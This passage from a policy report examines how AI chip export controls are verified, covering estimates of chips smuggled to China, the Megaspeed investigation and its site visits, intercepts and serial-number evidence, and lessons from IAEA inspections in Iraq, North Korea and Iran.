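| Epoch AI, export side | Through 2025 | 530,000 H100-equivalents | 180,000 to 1.6 million |
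| Epoch AI, Chinese side | Through 2025 | 700,000 H100-equivalents | 230,000 to 2.3 million |
| Epoch AI, combined | Through 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The combined range is narrower partly because Epoch AI averaged the two estimates, so a high guess on one side often cancelled a low guess on the other. This works well if the errors are unrelated, but Epoch AI acknowledges that some of the same chips probably appear on both sides, so the true range may be wider. It also modelled the Chinese side on CNAS's work, so the broad agreement between the two organizations is weaker evidence than if they had worked independently.

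If DeepSeek had 4,000 smuggled B200s, they would be equivalent to about 9,100 H100s, or 1.4% of Epoch AI's median estimate of the total. Even a perfect inspection in Inner Mongolia would therefore hardly change that estimate. An agency that wanted a better estimate would learn more from a broker's accounts, or from requiring the owners of a random sample of exported chips to prove where the chips were.

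### Using a finding without exposing its source

A secret finding is easiest to use in decisions that the government can make without publishing its evidence. BIS can refuse a licence because of a classified report. It can also put a company on the Entity List if an interagency committee finds reasonable cause, based on specific facts, to believe that the company threatens American security or foreign policy interests. The public notice usually gives only a short reason.

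That committee approved DeepSeek for the list in 2025, but the administration held the listing back, according to two people quoted by The Straits Times in June 2026. More than 100 other companies had also been approved but not listed. BIS had added no one to the list since the previous October because, the newspaper reported, the under secretary in charge wanted to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. When the story appeared, China's foreign ministry accused Washington of abusing the Entity List to contain Chinese companies, according to NDTV Profit's *DeepSeek Spared For Now*. Officials evidently considered the evidence against DeepSeek good enough, so more intelligence would not have ended the delay.

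A listing would also have had limited effect on DeepSeek's supply of Blackwells, since selling them to China already required a licence. It would do more against little-known companies, because an American supplier has surely heard of DeepSeek but may not know that a small trading company in Shenzhen buys for the army.

A criminal court demands much more. Under the Classified Information Procedures Act of 1980, prosecutors can ask the judge to accept an unclassified summary in place of a secret document. The judge may agree only if the summary leaves the defendant with substantially the same ability to make a defence. If the judge refuses and the Attorney General will not release the document, the judge can dismiss the charges. Prosecutors therefore prefer to use intelligence as a lead to other evidence they can show in court. If agents learn of a warehouse from an intercept, for example,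 they can seek its shipping papers and camera footage. In DeepSeek's case, much of that evidence would be in China, out of their reach.

American officials could share their findings with the countries where smugglers allegedly dismantled the servers. Malaysian police, for example, would need at least an address and a date to search a data centre before the chips left. But if only a few people knew the date, the smugglers could soon work out who had talked or whose phone was insecure. Waiting to share these details would protect the source, but the police would then be too late to stop the chips from leaving.

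Even an anonymous remark to a journalist can warn the company it concerns. After February 2026, DeepSeek knew that the Americans suspected its site in Inner Mongolia, so it could move the chips or look for an informant, while the public still had no evidence to examine.

### Intelligence officers at BIS

In 2025 two proposals tried to bring more intelligence to the officials who enforce the controls. Christian Chung, a former US intelligence officer, wrote that BIS depended on occasional emails, briefing books and calls from the intelligence agencies. Chung (2025), in *To Win the AI Race, Bolster Export Control Enforcement With Intelligence*, proposed placing about ten specialists at BIS. They would come from teams that already studied computing power and smuggling at agencies such as these:

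- The CIA, which runs human sources.
- The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications.
- The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses imagery.

The Treasury's financial intelligence office could send staff too. The specialists would trace smuggling routes and shell companies continuously, so that BIS could refuse a licence or add a company to the Unverified List before the chips left. Chung thought this would require only agreements between the agencies, with no new law or budget. He also wanted the government to declassify edited findings for exporters, such as patterns in shell companies' names, and to share more with chipmaking allies.

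CNAS proposed making export-control enforcement a top priority in the National Intelligence Priorities Framework, the classified document that guides what the agencies collect. It also proposed that the Director of National Intelligence and the Commerce Secretary set up a joint analysis team, and that Congress reward whistleblowers. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices American financial markets, already pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the resulting penalties. A whistleblower can often testify, which makes the information much easier to use than an intercept. Rewards might attract an accountant in Singapore but are unlikely to attract a technician in Inner Mongolia.

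Staffing would be difficult, because the NSA's AI centre has to compete within the agency for scarce experts. BIS lacks secure rooms and classified computers, though Chung suggested borrowing space from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. Chung accepted that ten people could not solve the problem of scale. BIS would also have to follow up what those ten found, which it had not always done when its own officers' checks were unfavourable.

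American policy also forbids the agencies from collecting foreign companies' secrets to give American companies a competitive advantage, but allows it to protect national security. An officer may therefore read a smuggler's invoices to find missing Blackwells. But an agency that entered DeepSeek's network to identify its chips would probably also see its training methods, which its American competitors would want. Chung reports that uncertainty about this boundary makes the agencies reluctant to commit staff, and he wants policymakers to clarify it.

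Companies may also object. BIS relies on them to report suspicious orders, and they may share less if they think spies will read their customer lists. Chung proposes keeping companies' compliance reports away from the staff who direct intelligence collection, and having inspectors general check that the two stay separate. This would protect the companies but remove part of the benefit, because an analyst who discovers a shell company needs sales records to learn what it bought. To limit the loss, the analyst could give BIS the shell company's name, and BIS staff could search the records without sending them back.

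## Megaspeed: site visits and intercepted communications about the same company

American inspectors can visit Singapore, Malaysia and Indonesia if the governments there agree, but they cannot inspect smuggled chips in Inner Mongolia. Megaspeed International, a cloud company in Singapore, has subsidiaries in Malaysia and Indonesia that imported large numbers of Nvidia chips. BIS suspected Megaspeed of diverting some of the chips to China and sent agents to question its management. American intelligence agencies also intercepted the communications of Alice Huang, one of its executives. Megaspeed is the only AI data-centre operator publicly known to have come under both kinds of scrutiny.

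By early December 2026 nobody had charged Megaspeed or Alice Huang with a crime, and the company denies wrongdoing. She is not related to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, but her relationship with him put the case on front pages.

### How much Megaspeed bought

Megaspeed began in 2023 as an offshore unit of 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud-computing company with state investors, according to Shilov's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*. In November 2023, a company belonging to Alice Huang sold Megaspeed to its current Singaporean owner. Four days later, Nvidia certified Megaspeed as an official cloud partner, according to a timeline in The Business Times' *How did Nvidia omit and deflect on Megaspeed for a year?*

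Jensen Huang later testified that Nvidia had first looked at Megaspeed's engineering, financing, land and power, and the commitments of its customers. Its main customer was Alibaba, the Chinese technology group. In January 2024 Megaspeed agreed to rent computing power to an Alibaba unit, an arrangement Washington had historically allowed, and in June Megaspeed's subsidiaries began importing chips. Nvidia had counted Alibaba's business in Megaspeed's favour, so identifying the main customer required no inspection or intercept.

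Press reports give very different totals for Megaspeed's purchases. The usual figure is about $2 billion, from a New York Times investigation of October 2025. The Business Times gives the same total for imports into South-east Asia "through December 2026", but lists it under February 2025, so the date may be a mistake. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Placed Megaspeed on No-Sales List After Records Request* (2026) puts purchases since 2023 at $4.6 billion to $4.8 billion, for more than 136,000 GPUs. That is about $35,000 per GPU, a plausible price for an H100 in a complete server.

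*Megaspeed records hit $13.3bn as Nvidia says its ‘policy is to comply’* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives the largest figure, about $13.3 billion in contracts listed in internal records that Reuters reviewed. That sum includes deposits, amendments and overlapping deals, so it is not a total for purchases. The lowest figure, $2 billion, would buy about 57,000 GPUs at $35,000 each, so an inspector who relied on it would look for fewer than half as many chips as one who relied on the EconoTimes figure.

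### From a records request to a visit

The American account of the investigation comes from a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice Departments. MeriTalk reports that they posted it on 17 November 2026, while The Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) dates it to the day before. With the Singaporean inquiry added from The Business Times, the sequence is this:

- **2024:** Commerce opens an investigation after its monitoring of chip sales turns up suspicious activity.
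- **February 2025:** Singapore begins investigating Megaspeed and its officers over possible false declarations about server purchases.
- **May 2025:** Commerce asks Nvidia for its records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed.
- **June 2025:** Nvidia puts Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. BIS agents and Singaporean police carry out an end-use check at Megaspeed and interview Alice Huang, then its chief executive.
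- **After the check, on a date the departments did not give:** Justice takes the lead in a criminal investigation.

The request for indirect sales mattered because data-centre operators often buy Nvidia's chips inside servers from other manufacturers. With those manufacturers' records, the agents could have compiled a list of serial numbers without relying on Megaspeed. The joint statement does not identify the items under investigation, so outsiders cannot tell whether the agents had such a list in June.

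The visit's location also limited what the agents could learn. RedState's *Commerce Praises Lutnick While Dodging the Biggest Question in the Nvidia Scandal* (2026) places the visit in Singapore, but Megaspeed's subsidiaries had imported the chips into Malaysia and Indonesia. In Singapore the agents could read records and question management, but they could not have counted servers in another country.

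Even the interview may have been of limited use, because Alice Huang, whom the agents questioned, may not have controlled the company. In February 2026 Singapore barred her from returning because she had given investigators inaccurate information about her role at Megaspeed, according to The Korea Times' *Malaysia probes Megaspeed subsidiary over possible AI chip diversion*. Nvidia's lawyer told a White House official that she was "not as important" in the company as she claimed, according to Stanciuc's *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (2026).

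The departments did not explain why Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed. Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that Nvidia had tried to inspect the equipment and Megaspeed had resisted, according to The News International's *Nvidia cut off Megaspeed after resistance to AI chip inspections, Huang says* (2026). He testified that Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, decided to stop the sales and that he himself learned of it later. The decision came within weeks of the government's request for sales records, which may also have influenced it.

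### Visits that Megaspeed said had cleared it

On 23 December 2025 Megaspeed responded to a Bloomberg report by citing "multiple on-site inspections and reviews" over the previous six months. The company said the visitors included BIS, Malaysia's Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry, and Nvidia, according to The Business Times' *No Malaysian probe yet into Nvidia customer Megaspeed’s unit*. It also said the inspections had found no evidence of illicit chip transfers. The table lists these visits and a later police search in Indonesia.

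| Visitor | When | What the visitor examined | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIS, with Singaporean police | June 2025 | Megaspeed in Singapore, with an interview of its chief executive | None, but a criminal investigation followed |
| Nvidia | Second half of 2025, by Megaspeed's account | Not published | Jensen Huang said Nvidia's own investigations had not led it to believe that Megaspeed diverted chips |
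| Malaysian ministry | Second half of 2025, by Megaspeed's account | Not published | Ministry says the Malaysian subsidiary "has never been cleared" |
| Indonesian police, at the FBI's request | 2026, before November | Premises of the Indonesian subsidiary | Server racks but no GPUs, according to one official |

The six months before 23 December began in late June, so Megaspeed may have meant the BIS check that the joint statement describes or a later one. In November 2026, Megaspeed repeated that it had cooperated with BIS inspections. But it did not say what BIS had examined or whether it had found violations, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*.

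Megaspeed said that Nvidia had inspected it, while Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, says Megaspeed resisted inspection. Both accounts can be true if Megaspeed let the inspectors in after losing its chip supply, when it had a strong reason to cooperate.

In November 2025, Jensen Huang told Bloomberg that Nvidia had found "no diversion" of its chips to China. A year later, he spoke more narrowly to the Senate about what Nvidia had believed at the time, according to Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*. He also told the senators that he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia's chips, according to Mollman and Feldman (2026) in *Jensen Huang hearing*. A finding of no diversion is only as reliable as the search behind it, and Nvidia has given few details of its search.

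The supplier's independence was also in doubt. Jensen Huang testified that his relationship with Alice Huang began in the second half of 2024, when her company was already a large customer. No public evidence shows that he interfered with any check, and his general counsel cut the company off while it was under investigation. But a government should not rely on an inspection by a seller whose chief executive is close to the buyer's chief executive. Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said after hearing Teter that Nvidia's controls had probably suited a maker of video-game chips, as reported in KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026).

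### Malaysia's answer

Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said on 10 November 2026 that his ministry had not opened an investigation into Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary. He said nobody had given the ministry evidence that the company had broken Malaysian law. The Business Times asked whether the ministry had made the visits that Megaspeed cited and what they had covered, but had not received a reply by the time it published.

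Three days later the ministry announced that it and the customs department were investigating whether any of the chips had left Malaysia. It said Speedmatrix had never been cleared of wrongdoing, which cast doubt on Megaspeed's claim but did not establish whether the visits had taken place. The prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, said there was no evidence that the hardware had left. His statement is compatible with the ministry's, since a lack of evidence does not clear the company.

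Compliance with Malaysian law was also a poor test of whether chips had gone to China. Speedmatrix needed no permit to import them, and Malaysia has required a permit to export high-performance American AI chips only since July 2025. The New York Times found more than 200 shipments of restricted Nvidia technology to Speedmatrix between June 2024 and June 2025. If some of those chips had left Malaysia in the spring of 2025, the lack of an export permit would not have been a breach. Singapore's authorities also suspect false statements to customs, which are a separate offence. They say that servers declared for Malaysia may have gone elsewhere.

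### Chips bought and chips found

On 12 November 2026 Megaspeed announced that it had hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its GPUs, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). Megaspeed said that BIS, Nvidia and the Malaysian ministry had already inspected it. The need for a census suggests that none of them had produced a complete count, or at least none that Megaspeed could cite.

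The clearest gap between what Megaspeed bought and what has been found is in Indonesia. The Straits Times' *Indonesian police find empty server racks during raid on Megaspeed subsidiary* (2026) reports that police found no GPUs, and that the racks they found appeared never to have been unpacked or used. Its source, a senior Indonesian official who was not authorized to speak, alleged that most of Megaspeed's Nvidia hardware had probably gone to Indonesia and that investigators believed much of it had continued to China, possibly by private jet.

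Unused racks are good evidence that nobody installed chips in them, but they don't show where the chips went. The newspaper's account also doesn't make clear which premises the police inspected. Megaspeed's subsidiary uses another company's office in Jakarta and rents data-centre space in an industrial estate 45 kilometres to the east, and an empty office would be much weaker evidence than an empty data centre.

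The private jet is unlikely to have been the main route. If half of the 136,000 GPUs had gone that way, in 8,500 servers of 130 kilograms each, they would have weighed 1,105 tonnes. A large business jet carries about two and a half tonnes, or 19 servers, so the shipment would have taken about 450 flights. Carrying only the GPU boards would have saved weight, but ordinary air freight with false papers would still have been simpler.

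Electricity use offers another check on the number of chips that does not depend on Megaspeed's honesty. At ten kilowatts per eight-GPU server, 136,000 GPUs would draw 170 megawatts before cooling. The Business Times cites a Bloomberg report that Bridge Data Centres had set aside 68.4 megawatts for Megaspeed at a Malaysian site but had reassigned it to another company by February 2026. That capacity would have powered about 55,000 GPUs. Megaspeed also used other landlords, including DayOne, which cut ties with Speedmatrix after the United States blacklisted it, according to Malaysiakini's *Data centre giant cuts ties with Megaspeed's M'sian unit amid Nvidia controversy* (2026). Investigators could ask every landlord how much power Megaspeed leased and how much it used each month. If the total came to 70 megawatts, most of the chips would have to be in storage or somewhere else.

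Bloomberg found that Megaspeed had imported another $787 million worth of Nvidia chips after Nvidia's June 2025 ban. Chris McGuire, the former National Security Council official who had warned about exports in the DeepSeek case, asked whether the ban had covered Megaspeed's subsidiaries. The chips may also have come from server makers or distributors that had bought them before the ban. Unlike a company's own no-sell list, an Entity List entry applies to every supplier of controlled goods.

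### Serial numbers in Shanghai

Reporters found the clearest physical evidence without entering a building. Megaspeed's 2024 investor presentation illustrated its largest data centre with an image of a Shanghai project linked to Alice Huang. In November 2026, a Chinese company with equipment at that site offered a server rack as security for a 96 million yuan loan, and the lender's filing gave the rack's serial number. Bloomberg entered the number in a public warranty database, which identified the rack as a Gigabyte product with 72 Nvidia GB300 GPUs, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*.

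A serial number is more trustworthy in a loan filing than on a box prepared for an inspector. The lender needs it to identify what it could seize, and the borrower gains nothing from telling a foreign government where the rack is. A dishonest borrower might still pledge equipment it did not own. But the rack could be traced only to Gigabyte, a Taiwanese manufacturer, which declined to tell Bloomberg who had first bought it. Nothing published shows that the rack passed through Megaspeed.

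Bloomberg also traced 22 Dell servers with Nvidia's H800 chips to Shanghai Longteng, a company that Alice Huang founded. A person familiar with Dell's sale confirmed the serial numbers. According to Business Today's *Nvidia's banned H800, H100 and H200 chips found at Shanghai AI facility*, the buyer was Aperia Cloud Services, a different Singaporean company, and reporters could not establish how the servers reached Shanghai or whether Huang was involved. Aperia denies wrongdoing. American investigators could probably learn more from the same serial numbers, because server makers depend on a steady supply of Nvidia chips and have reason to answer BIS's questions.

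### Alibaba's rented computing power

Megaspeed could serve a Chinese customer without sending chips to China. Alibaba's Singaporean subsidiary, Apex Enterprise Solutions, appears repeatedly in 110 internal contract approvals from 2024 and 2025 that Reuters reviewed. Two entries from March 2025 record refundable deposits from Apex of $2.12 billion for 615 computing modules and $1.52 billion for 440 systems with Blackwell chips.

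Both deposits come to about $3.45 million per unit, roughly the price of a rack with 72 Blackwell GPUs. If each unit was such a rack, Apex had arranged to use more than a thousand. Five would exceed the threshold for remote access that BIS set in November 2026. A separate $1.1 billion agreement added 44,820 petaflops of computing power (a petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second). Nvidia rates a GB200 rack at 180 petaflops for 16-bit arithmetic, and 44,820 ÷ 180 is exactly 249, so the agreement was probably for 249 racks. An inspector could look for 249 racks much more easily than for 44,820 petaflops.

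These records describe agreements, but Reuters could not establish which ones the parties carried out. The records do not name the final users of the computing power, and they do not show that anyone in China used it remotely or that hardware went there. Alibaba has said that Apex never diverted chips.

If Megaspeed only rented its chips to Alibaba, every site visit could have had a favourable result. BIS did not announce until November 2026 that it interpreted its older rule as covering some such rentals, so an inspector who saw the Alibaba contract in June 2025 could still have reported nothing wrong.

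### The surveillance of Alice Huang

The intelligence on Alice Huang concerned her contacts. American intelligence reports normally conceal the names of Americans in intercepted communications, and officials who need a name must request it. According to NDTV, which summarizes New York Times reports, officials asked for the name of an American in her communications and learned that it was Jensen Huang. The Times reported that aides had briefed President Trump on the surveillance about a year before the story became public in November 2026.

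Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, oversaw the drafting of a classified memo warning that the relationship could be part of a Chinese intelligence operation. NDTV reports that the memo was drafted in 2025 and that senior officials with high security clearances received it before Trump's visit to China in May 2026. According to the Times, intelligence officials had concluded that China's Ministry of State Security, its main civilian spy agency, had recruited Alice Huang to gather information on Jensen Huang.

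Other accounts are less certain. According to MeriTalk, CNN reported that the intercepts indicated an affair but that US officials disagreed about the evidence of recruitment, and that Attorney General Todd Blanche said investigators had not concluded whether she was a spy. The Washington Post reported that the memo had made the CIA's wording stronger. If so, the memo's readers would have thought the evidence was stronger than the CIA did.

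The dispute is partly over whether contact with China's security ministry shows that an executive works for it. Chinese law obliges citizens to support state intelligence work, so a Chinese executive may deal with the ministry without having become its agent. To show recruitment, an intercept would normally have to contain an instruction, a payment or a report. The published accounts do not quote any. China's embassy in Washington called the reports an unsubstantiated smear. Jensen Huang told House committees that he did not believe she was a spy or that he had ever given her confidential information, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang wraps marathon 12-hour interview, but leaves lawmakers frustrated* (2026).

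The published accounts of the surveillance do not describe any message about a shipment, a customer or the location of a server, although such messages may exist but remain secret. Even proof that a ministry had told her to befriend Nvidia's chief executive would not show that Megaspeed sent anything to China, and Megaspeed could have diverted chips without employing a spy. The intercepts did give American officials a reason to examine the company more closely and to be wary of assurances from Nvidia.

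### The five questions

The table applies the five questions about exported chips to public information about Megaspeed. The BIS agents' report and the intercepts are still secret and may contain better answers.

| Question | Site visits | Intercepts | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are the delivered chips at the site? | None at the Indonesian premises, no full count elsewhere | No published answer | Trade records show deliveries to the region |
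| Have they stayed there? | No published answer | No published answer | Chips at a linked site in Shanghai, with no proven route from Megaspeed |
| Are they running? | Racks unused at the Indonesian premises, no answer elsewhere | No published answer | Landlords' electricity records could help |
| Who uses them? | No published answer | No published answer | Contracts with Alibaba's subsidiary |
| For what work? | No published answer | No published answer | Press reports that Alibaba trained AI models at overseas data centres |

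More of the publicly known answer to the fourth question came from company records than from inspectors or intelligence agencies. There is little evidence on the fifth. Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, cited the reports about Alibaba in a letter to the Commerce Department, but according to MeriTalk's summary, she did not connect the training to Megaspeed's chips.

### Seventeen months without a listing

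BIS added Megaspeed and Apex to the Entity List on 23 November 2026. Speedmatrix is also on the list. The government cited a "significant risk" of Megaspeed "being or becoming involved in" diversion. That is a much lower standard than proof of smuggling, and BIS may well have been able to meet it in June 2025. By then it had questioned Megaspeed's chief executive, and Nvidia had stopped selling to the company.

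Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said four agencies had wanted Megaspeed on the list for months, but "Commerce has the pen". A committee of representatives from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and, where appropriate, the Treasury decides on listings. It can add a company by majority vote, but Commerce then has to publish the change. Megaspeed may have been caught in the same freeze on listings as DeepSeek. In the joint statement, neither department explained the delay.

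RedState, a conservative website, cites New York Times reporting that the Justice Department asked Commerce's agents to pause their work. Prosecutors often ask for this when they take over a case, because a second set of interviews can produce conflicting testimony or warn suspects. Commerce says that its agents followed procedure.

But secrecy was a weak reason to delay a listing, because Megaspeed had known about the investigation since June 2025, when American agents and Singaporean police came to question its chief executive. Meanwhile, it kept importing chips. BIS could also have acted without a public listing, as it can tell individual suppliers by private letter that they need a licence for a particular customer.

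The secret evidence was poorly suited to prompting a restriction because the Rubio memo was about a possible threat to Jensen Huang and went to officials preparing for a presidential trip. Trump invited Huang on the trip anyway after seeing news reports that Huang had been left out. Huang says he never received a "defensive briefing", the warning that security officials can give to someone a foreign intelligence service may be targeting.

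American officials do not seem to have shared enough with Singapore either. According to RedState, Singapore's authorities held Alice Huang's passport for eight months while they sought American help in tracing server shipments, and two people familiar with the case told reporters that Washington's cooperation was limited. The two governments needed each other's help, because Singapore could question Huang and had reason to suspect false declarations, while the United States could obtain Nvidia's sales records.

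Publicity seems to have ended the delay. Within three weeks of the relationship becoming public in early November 2026, the government published its account of the investigation, announced the new rule on remote access and listed Megaspeed. No new inspection or intercept is publicly known to have changed the evidence in that time.

### Proceedings in December 2026

The American criminal investigation continues without charges. The 17 defendants whom the two departments mentioned in their statement belong to six other smuggling investigations.

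Nvidia's board opened an inquiry into whether a foreign intelligence service had targeted Jensen Huang. Huang resigned on 12 November, and Nvidia reinstated him later that month after Trump said US officials believed Huang posed no security risk. It is unclear how the officials could have established this. According to the Associated Press' *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang faces a widening inquiry as livid lawmakers demand answers*, Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said Huang had testified that federal investigators had not questioned anyone at Nvidia about his situation.

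House committees interviewed Jensen Huang on 1 December and Teter on 2 December, and lawmakers said the two had contradicted each other. At the Senate hearing on 3 December, committee chairman Tim Scott said he would demand that Nvidia preserve all its records on the matter (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Congressional investigators are due to interview Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on 17 December.

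Singapore and Malaysia are still investigating Megaspeed and its subsidiary. Singapore has brought charges only in the separate Aperia case, against five people and six companies. Aperia's chief executive has pleaded not guilty and awaits trial. Shi Bingzhe, an executive of two companies that bought 917 servers from Aperia, faces 41 charges and is due in court on 4 January 2027.

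## Iraq, North Korea and Iran: nuclear inspectors and secret intelligence

BIS agents and American intelligence agencies both looked into Megaspeed, but no published account shows that an inspector used an intercept to decide which building to visit. Nuclear inspectors have used intelligence this way since 1991. Most work for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a Vienna-based organization that reports to the United Nations on whether states are using nuclear material for weapons.

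Nearly every state without nuclear weapons has promised, under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, not to acquire them. Each declares its nuclear material and the sites that hold it, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check the declaration. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) found no state that had tried to divert a significant quantity of material from a site under these inspections. (The IAEA counts 8 kilograms of plutonium as significant, roughly enough for one bomb.) States that wanted a bomb usually built secret sites instead, and the original system gave the IAEA few means of finding them. Baker reports that some experts say the negotiators had expected national intelligence agencies to find such sites.

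### Iraq's undeclared sites

Before the 1991 Gulf War, IAEA inspectors visited the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad twice a year. The areas they inspected covered little more than a quarter of the site, according to *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (Thorne, 1992), written by a former member of the agency's Iraq team. The press had speculated about the rest of the site, but the inspectors had no hard information about it.

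After Iraq's defeat, the UN Security Council ordered it to declare and give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes and its long-range missiles. The Council put the IAEA in charge of the nuclear inspections and created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to deal with the other weapons and assist the IAEA. Inspectors could go anywhere without notice. Iraq agreed only under heavy pressure, including an implicit threat of renewed war, so its consent was much less free than that of a data-centre operator who wants more chips.

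The first team, of 35 people, arrived in May 1991. Iraqi staff helped it find the declared uranium, some of which they had buried in farmland during the bombing. The team found no proof of a secret programme, because somebody had stripped the suspect buildings and burned records. But at Tarmiya, where Iraq claimed to make transformers, the inspectors noticed that the electricity supply was far too large for that work.

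The intelligence then improved. Reconnaissance pictures showed Iraqis digging up large discs near Tuwaitha just after the team had left. The discs turned out to be magnets from calutrons, machines that use them to enrich uranium for a bomb. After information about calutrons also surfaced, veterans of the American calutron programme of the 1940s studied the inspectors' photographs of Tarmiya, and the Iraqi effort became much clearer.

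In late June, the second team visited a military camp that had received the equipment, but Iraqi officials refused to let the inspectors in. When the officials admitted them three days later, the equipment was gone. Three days after that, the inspectors again knew where it was, and this time they arrived without warning. The guards also refused them entry, but two inspectors climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving by a rear exit. Two others chased it by car and photographed nearly a hundred heavy vehicles loaded with the equipment.

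The tip was accurate both times, but the Iraqis had time to hide everything only at the first camp. On 7 July Iraq declared three methods of enriching uranium and nearly 400 tonnes of previously unreported uranium.

In September a defector's tip led inspectors to an office building in Baghdad and the room that held Iraq's nuclear documents, according to the Wisconsin Project's *U.S. Is Building Up a Picture of Vast Iraqi Atom Program*. Iraqi officials kept the team in the car park for three days and nights because the inspectors refused to hand over the papers. One of the papers was a progress report on designing a bomb. The report was better evidence than the defector's word because other governments could read it without trusting him or the agency that had questioned him.

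Inspectors could not confirm some tips. In February 1992 they visited several sites that UNSCOM had chosen, including one that supposedly hid an underground reactor, and found no evidence of nuclear work. Iraq might have cleaned the sites beforehand, but it is hard to remove a reactor without leaving signs.

### Spying from inside the inspections

UNSCOM later asked the United States to help it find out how Iraq hid its weapons. The Americans supplied reconnaissance photographs and installed equipment in Iraq that intercepted the security services' coded radio messages. Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament* reports that American officials gave UNSCOM's chairman, Richard Butler, and his American deputy the parts of the messages that concerned banned weapons and kept the rest.

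In January 1999 newspapers reported that the information had helped the United States choose targets for air strikes on Iraq the month before. American officials answered that Iraq was to blame, because the same institutions guarded both its illegal weapons and the regime.

On 2 March Gellman (1999) reported in the Washington Post on another operation, which UNSCOM had not authorized and did not benefit from. In 1996 American technicians installed equipment to send pictures from UNSCOM's cameras to its Baghdad headquarters. According to Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*, they also hid antennas in the equipment to pick up messages between Iraqi commanders and their units.

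According to CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*, a White House spokesman said everything the United States did was to support UNSCOM, but would not comment on whether UNSCOM had known about the operation. Butler, his predecessor Rolf Ekeus and UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan denied knowing about it. They worried that the charges would make future arms agreements harder to verify.

Iraq banned inspections in August 1998 and monitoring in October, and the last inspectors left in December, just before the air strikes. The disclosures did not cause their departure but made it harder to send UNSCOM back. Russia called for the organization to be abolished, and Butler, already facing criticism in the Security Council, did not seek another term.

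A UN panel proposed stricter rules in *Letter dated 27 March 1999, from the Chairman of the Panels* (Amorim, 1999). It recommended using UN employees where possible and making the relationship with intelligence providers "one-way only", so that states would supply information and receive none in return. Inspectors could still talk to those states to clarify a tip. The one-way rule protects the host, but an intelligence agency that never learns what the inspectors found cannot easily tell which of its informants were right.

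In December 1999 the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with a new body, UNMOVIC, that followed these rules. Iraq did not admit its inspectors until November 2002. Hans Blix, who led them, later said that intelligence tips had led to finds in only three cases, none involving weapons of mass destruction. This record gave good reason to doubt the tips. The United States and its allies still invaded in March 2003, and American searchers found no stockpiles of such weapons.

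### A special inspection that North Korea refused

North Korea's inspection agreement with the IAEA took effect in April 1992. The country declared that it had separated a small amount of plutonium from reactor fuel once, in 1990. IAEA inspectors took samples at Yongbyon, its main nuclear site, to test this account.

One form of plutonium slowly decays into the element americium, and separating the plutonium removes any americium already there. The amount of americium in a sample therefore shows roughly how long ago someone separated the plutonium. The samples indicated several separations over about three years, so North Korea had probably made more plutonium than it admitted.

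More plutonium would have meant more waste. American satellite pictures showed two places at Yongbyon that looked like waste stores, and signs that someone had tried to disguise them. In February 1993 the IAEA demanded a special inspection, which goes beyond the sites a state has declared. North Korea refused. American officials then showed the pictures to the IAEA's governing board in a closed meeting, and the board backed the demand. In March North Korea announced that it would leave the treaty.

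North Korea objected that the sites were military and that the IAEA was relying on material from an enemy. The pictures did come from an enemy, but the IAEA's questions had begun with its own samples. Inspectors can defend using a tip much more easily when they already have their own reason to ask.

The pictures could not show what was inside the buildings, and nobody could find out without a visit. The IAEA still reported North Korea to the Security Council. As Baker explains, the agency can do this when it cannot verify compliance, even if it has not proved a violation. BIS applies a similar principle when it puts a company on its Unverified List. The report did not stop North Korea for good. A 1994 deal with the United States froze its plutonium production, but North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

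### The Iranian archive

The failure in Iraq led the IAEA to negotiate the Additional Protocol, an optional agreement that gives its inspectors stronger powers. They may visit almost any location, usually with 24 hours' notice, and take environmental samples. For example, they can wipe a surface with a cloth and have a laboratory check it for uranium particles.

In January 2018 Israeli agents broke into a warehouse in Tehran and took a large archive of papers and discs about Iran's past nuclear work. Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister, presented it publicly in April. In September he named a second warehouse, at Turquzabad, and said it had held nuclear equipment and material. Iran dismissed both claims. The IAEA could not accept them on Israel's word alone, because Israel might have selected the documents to mislead or forged some of them.

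IAEA inspectors took samples at Turquzabad in early 2019. Somebody had already removed containers from the site, but the samples still held particles of processed uranium. In 2020 the agency asked to visit two more places. Iran refused for months, objecting to questions based on documents from Israel, and then agreed. Baker reports that all three sites had uranium particles that Iran struggled to explain.

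The samples gave other governments evidence they could accept without trusting Israel. The samples did not confirm everything in the archive, because a uranium particle shows that someone handled uranium but not who ordered the work or whether it was for a bomb.

Baker found no major failure of inspections under the Additional Protocol, but this is weak evidence that such inspections are reliable, because Iran is the only state known to have pursued a weapons programme while the protocol applied. Iran denies that it has ever sought a bomb.

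### Access to Iran in late 2026

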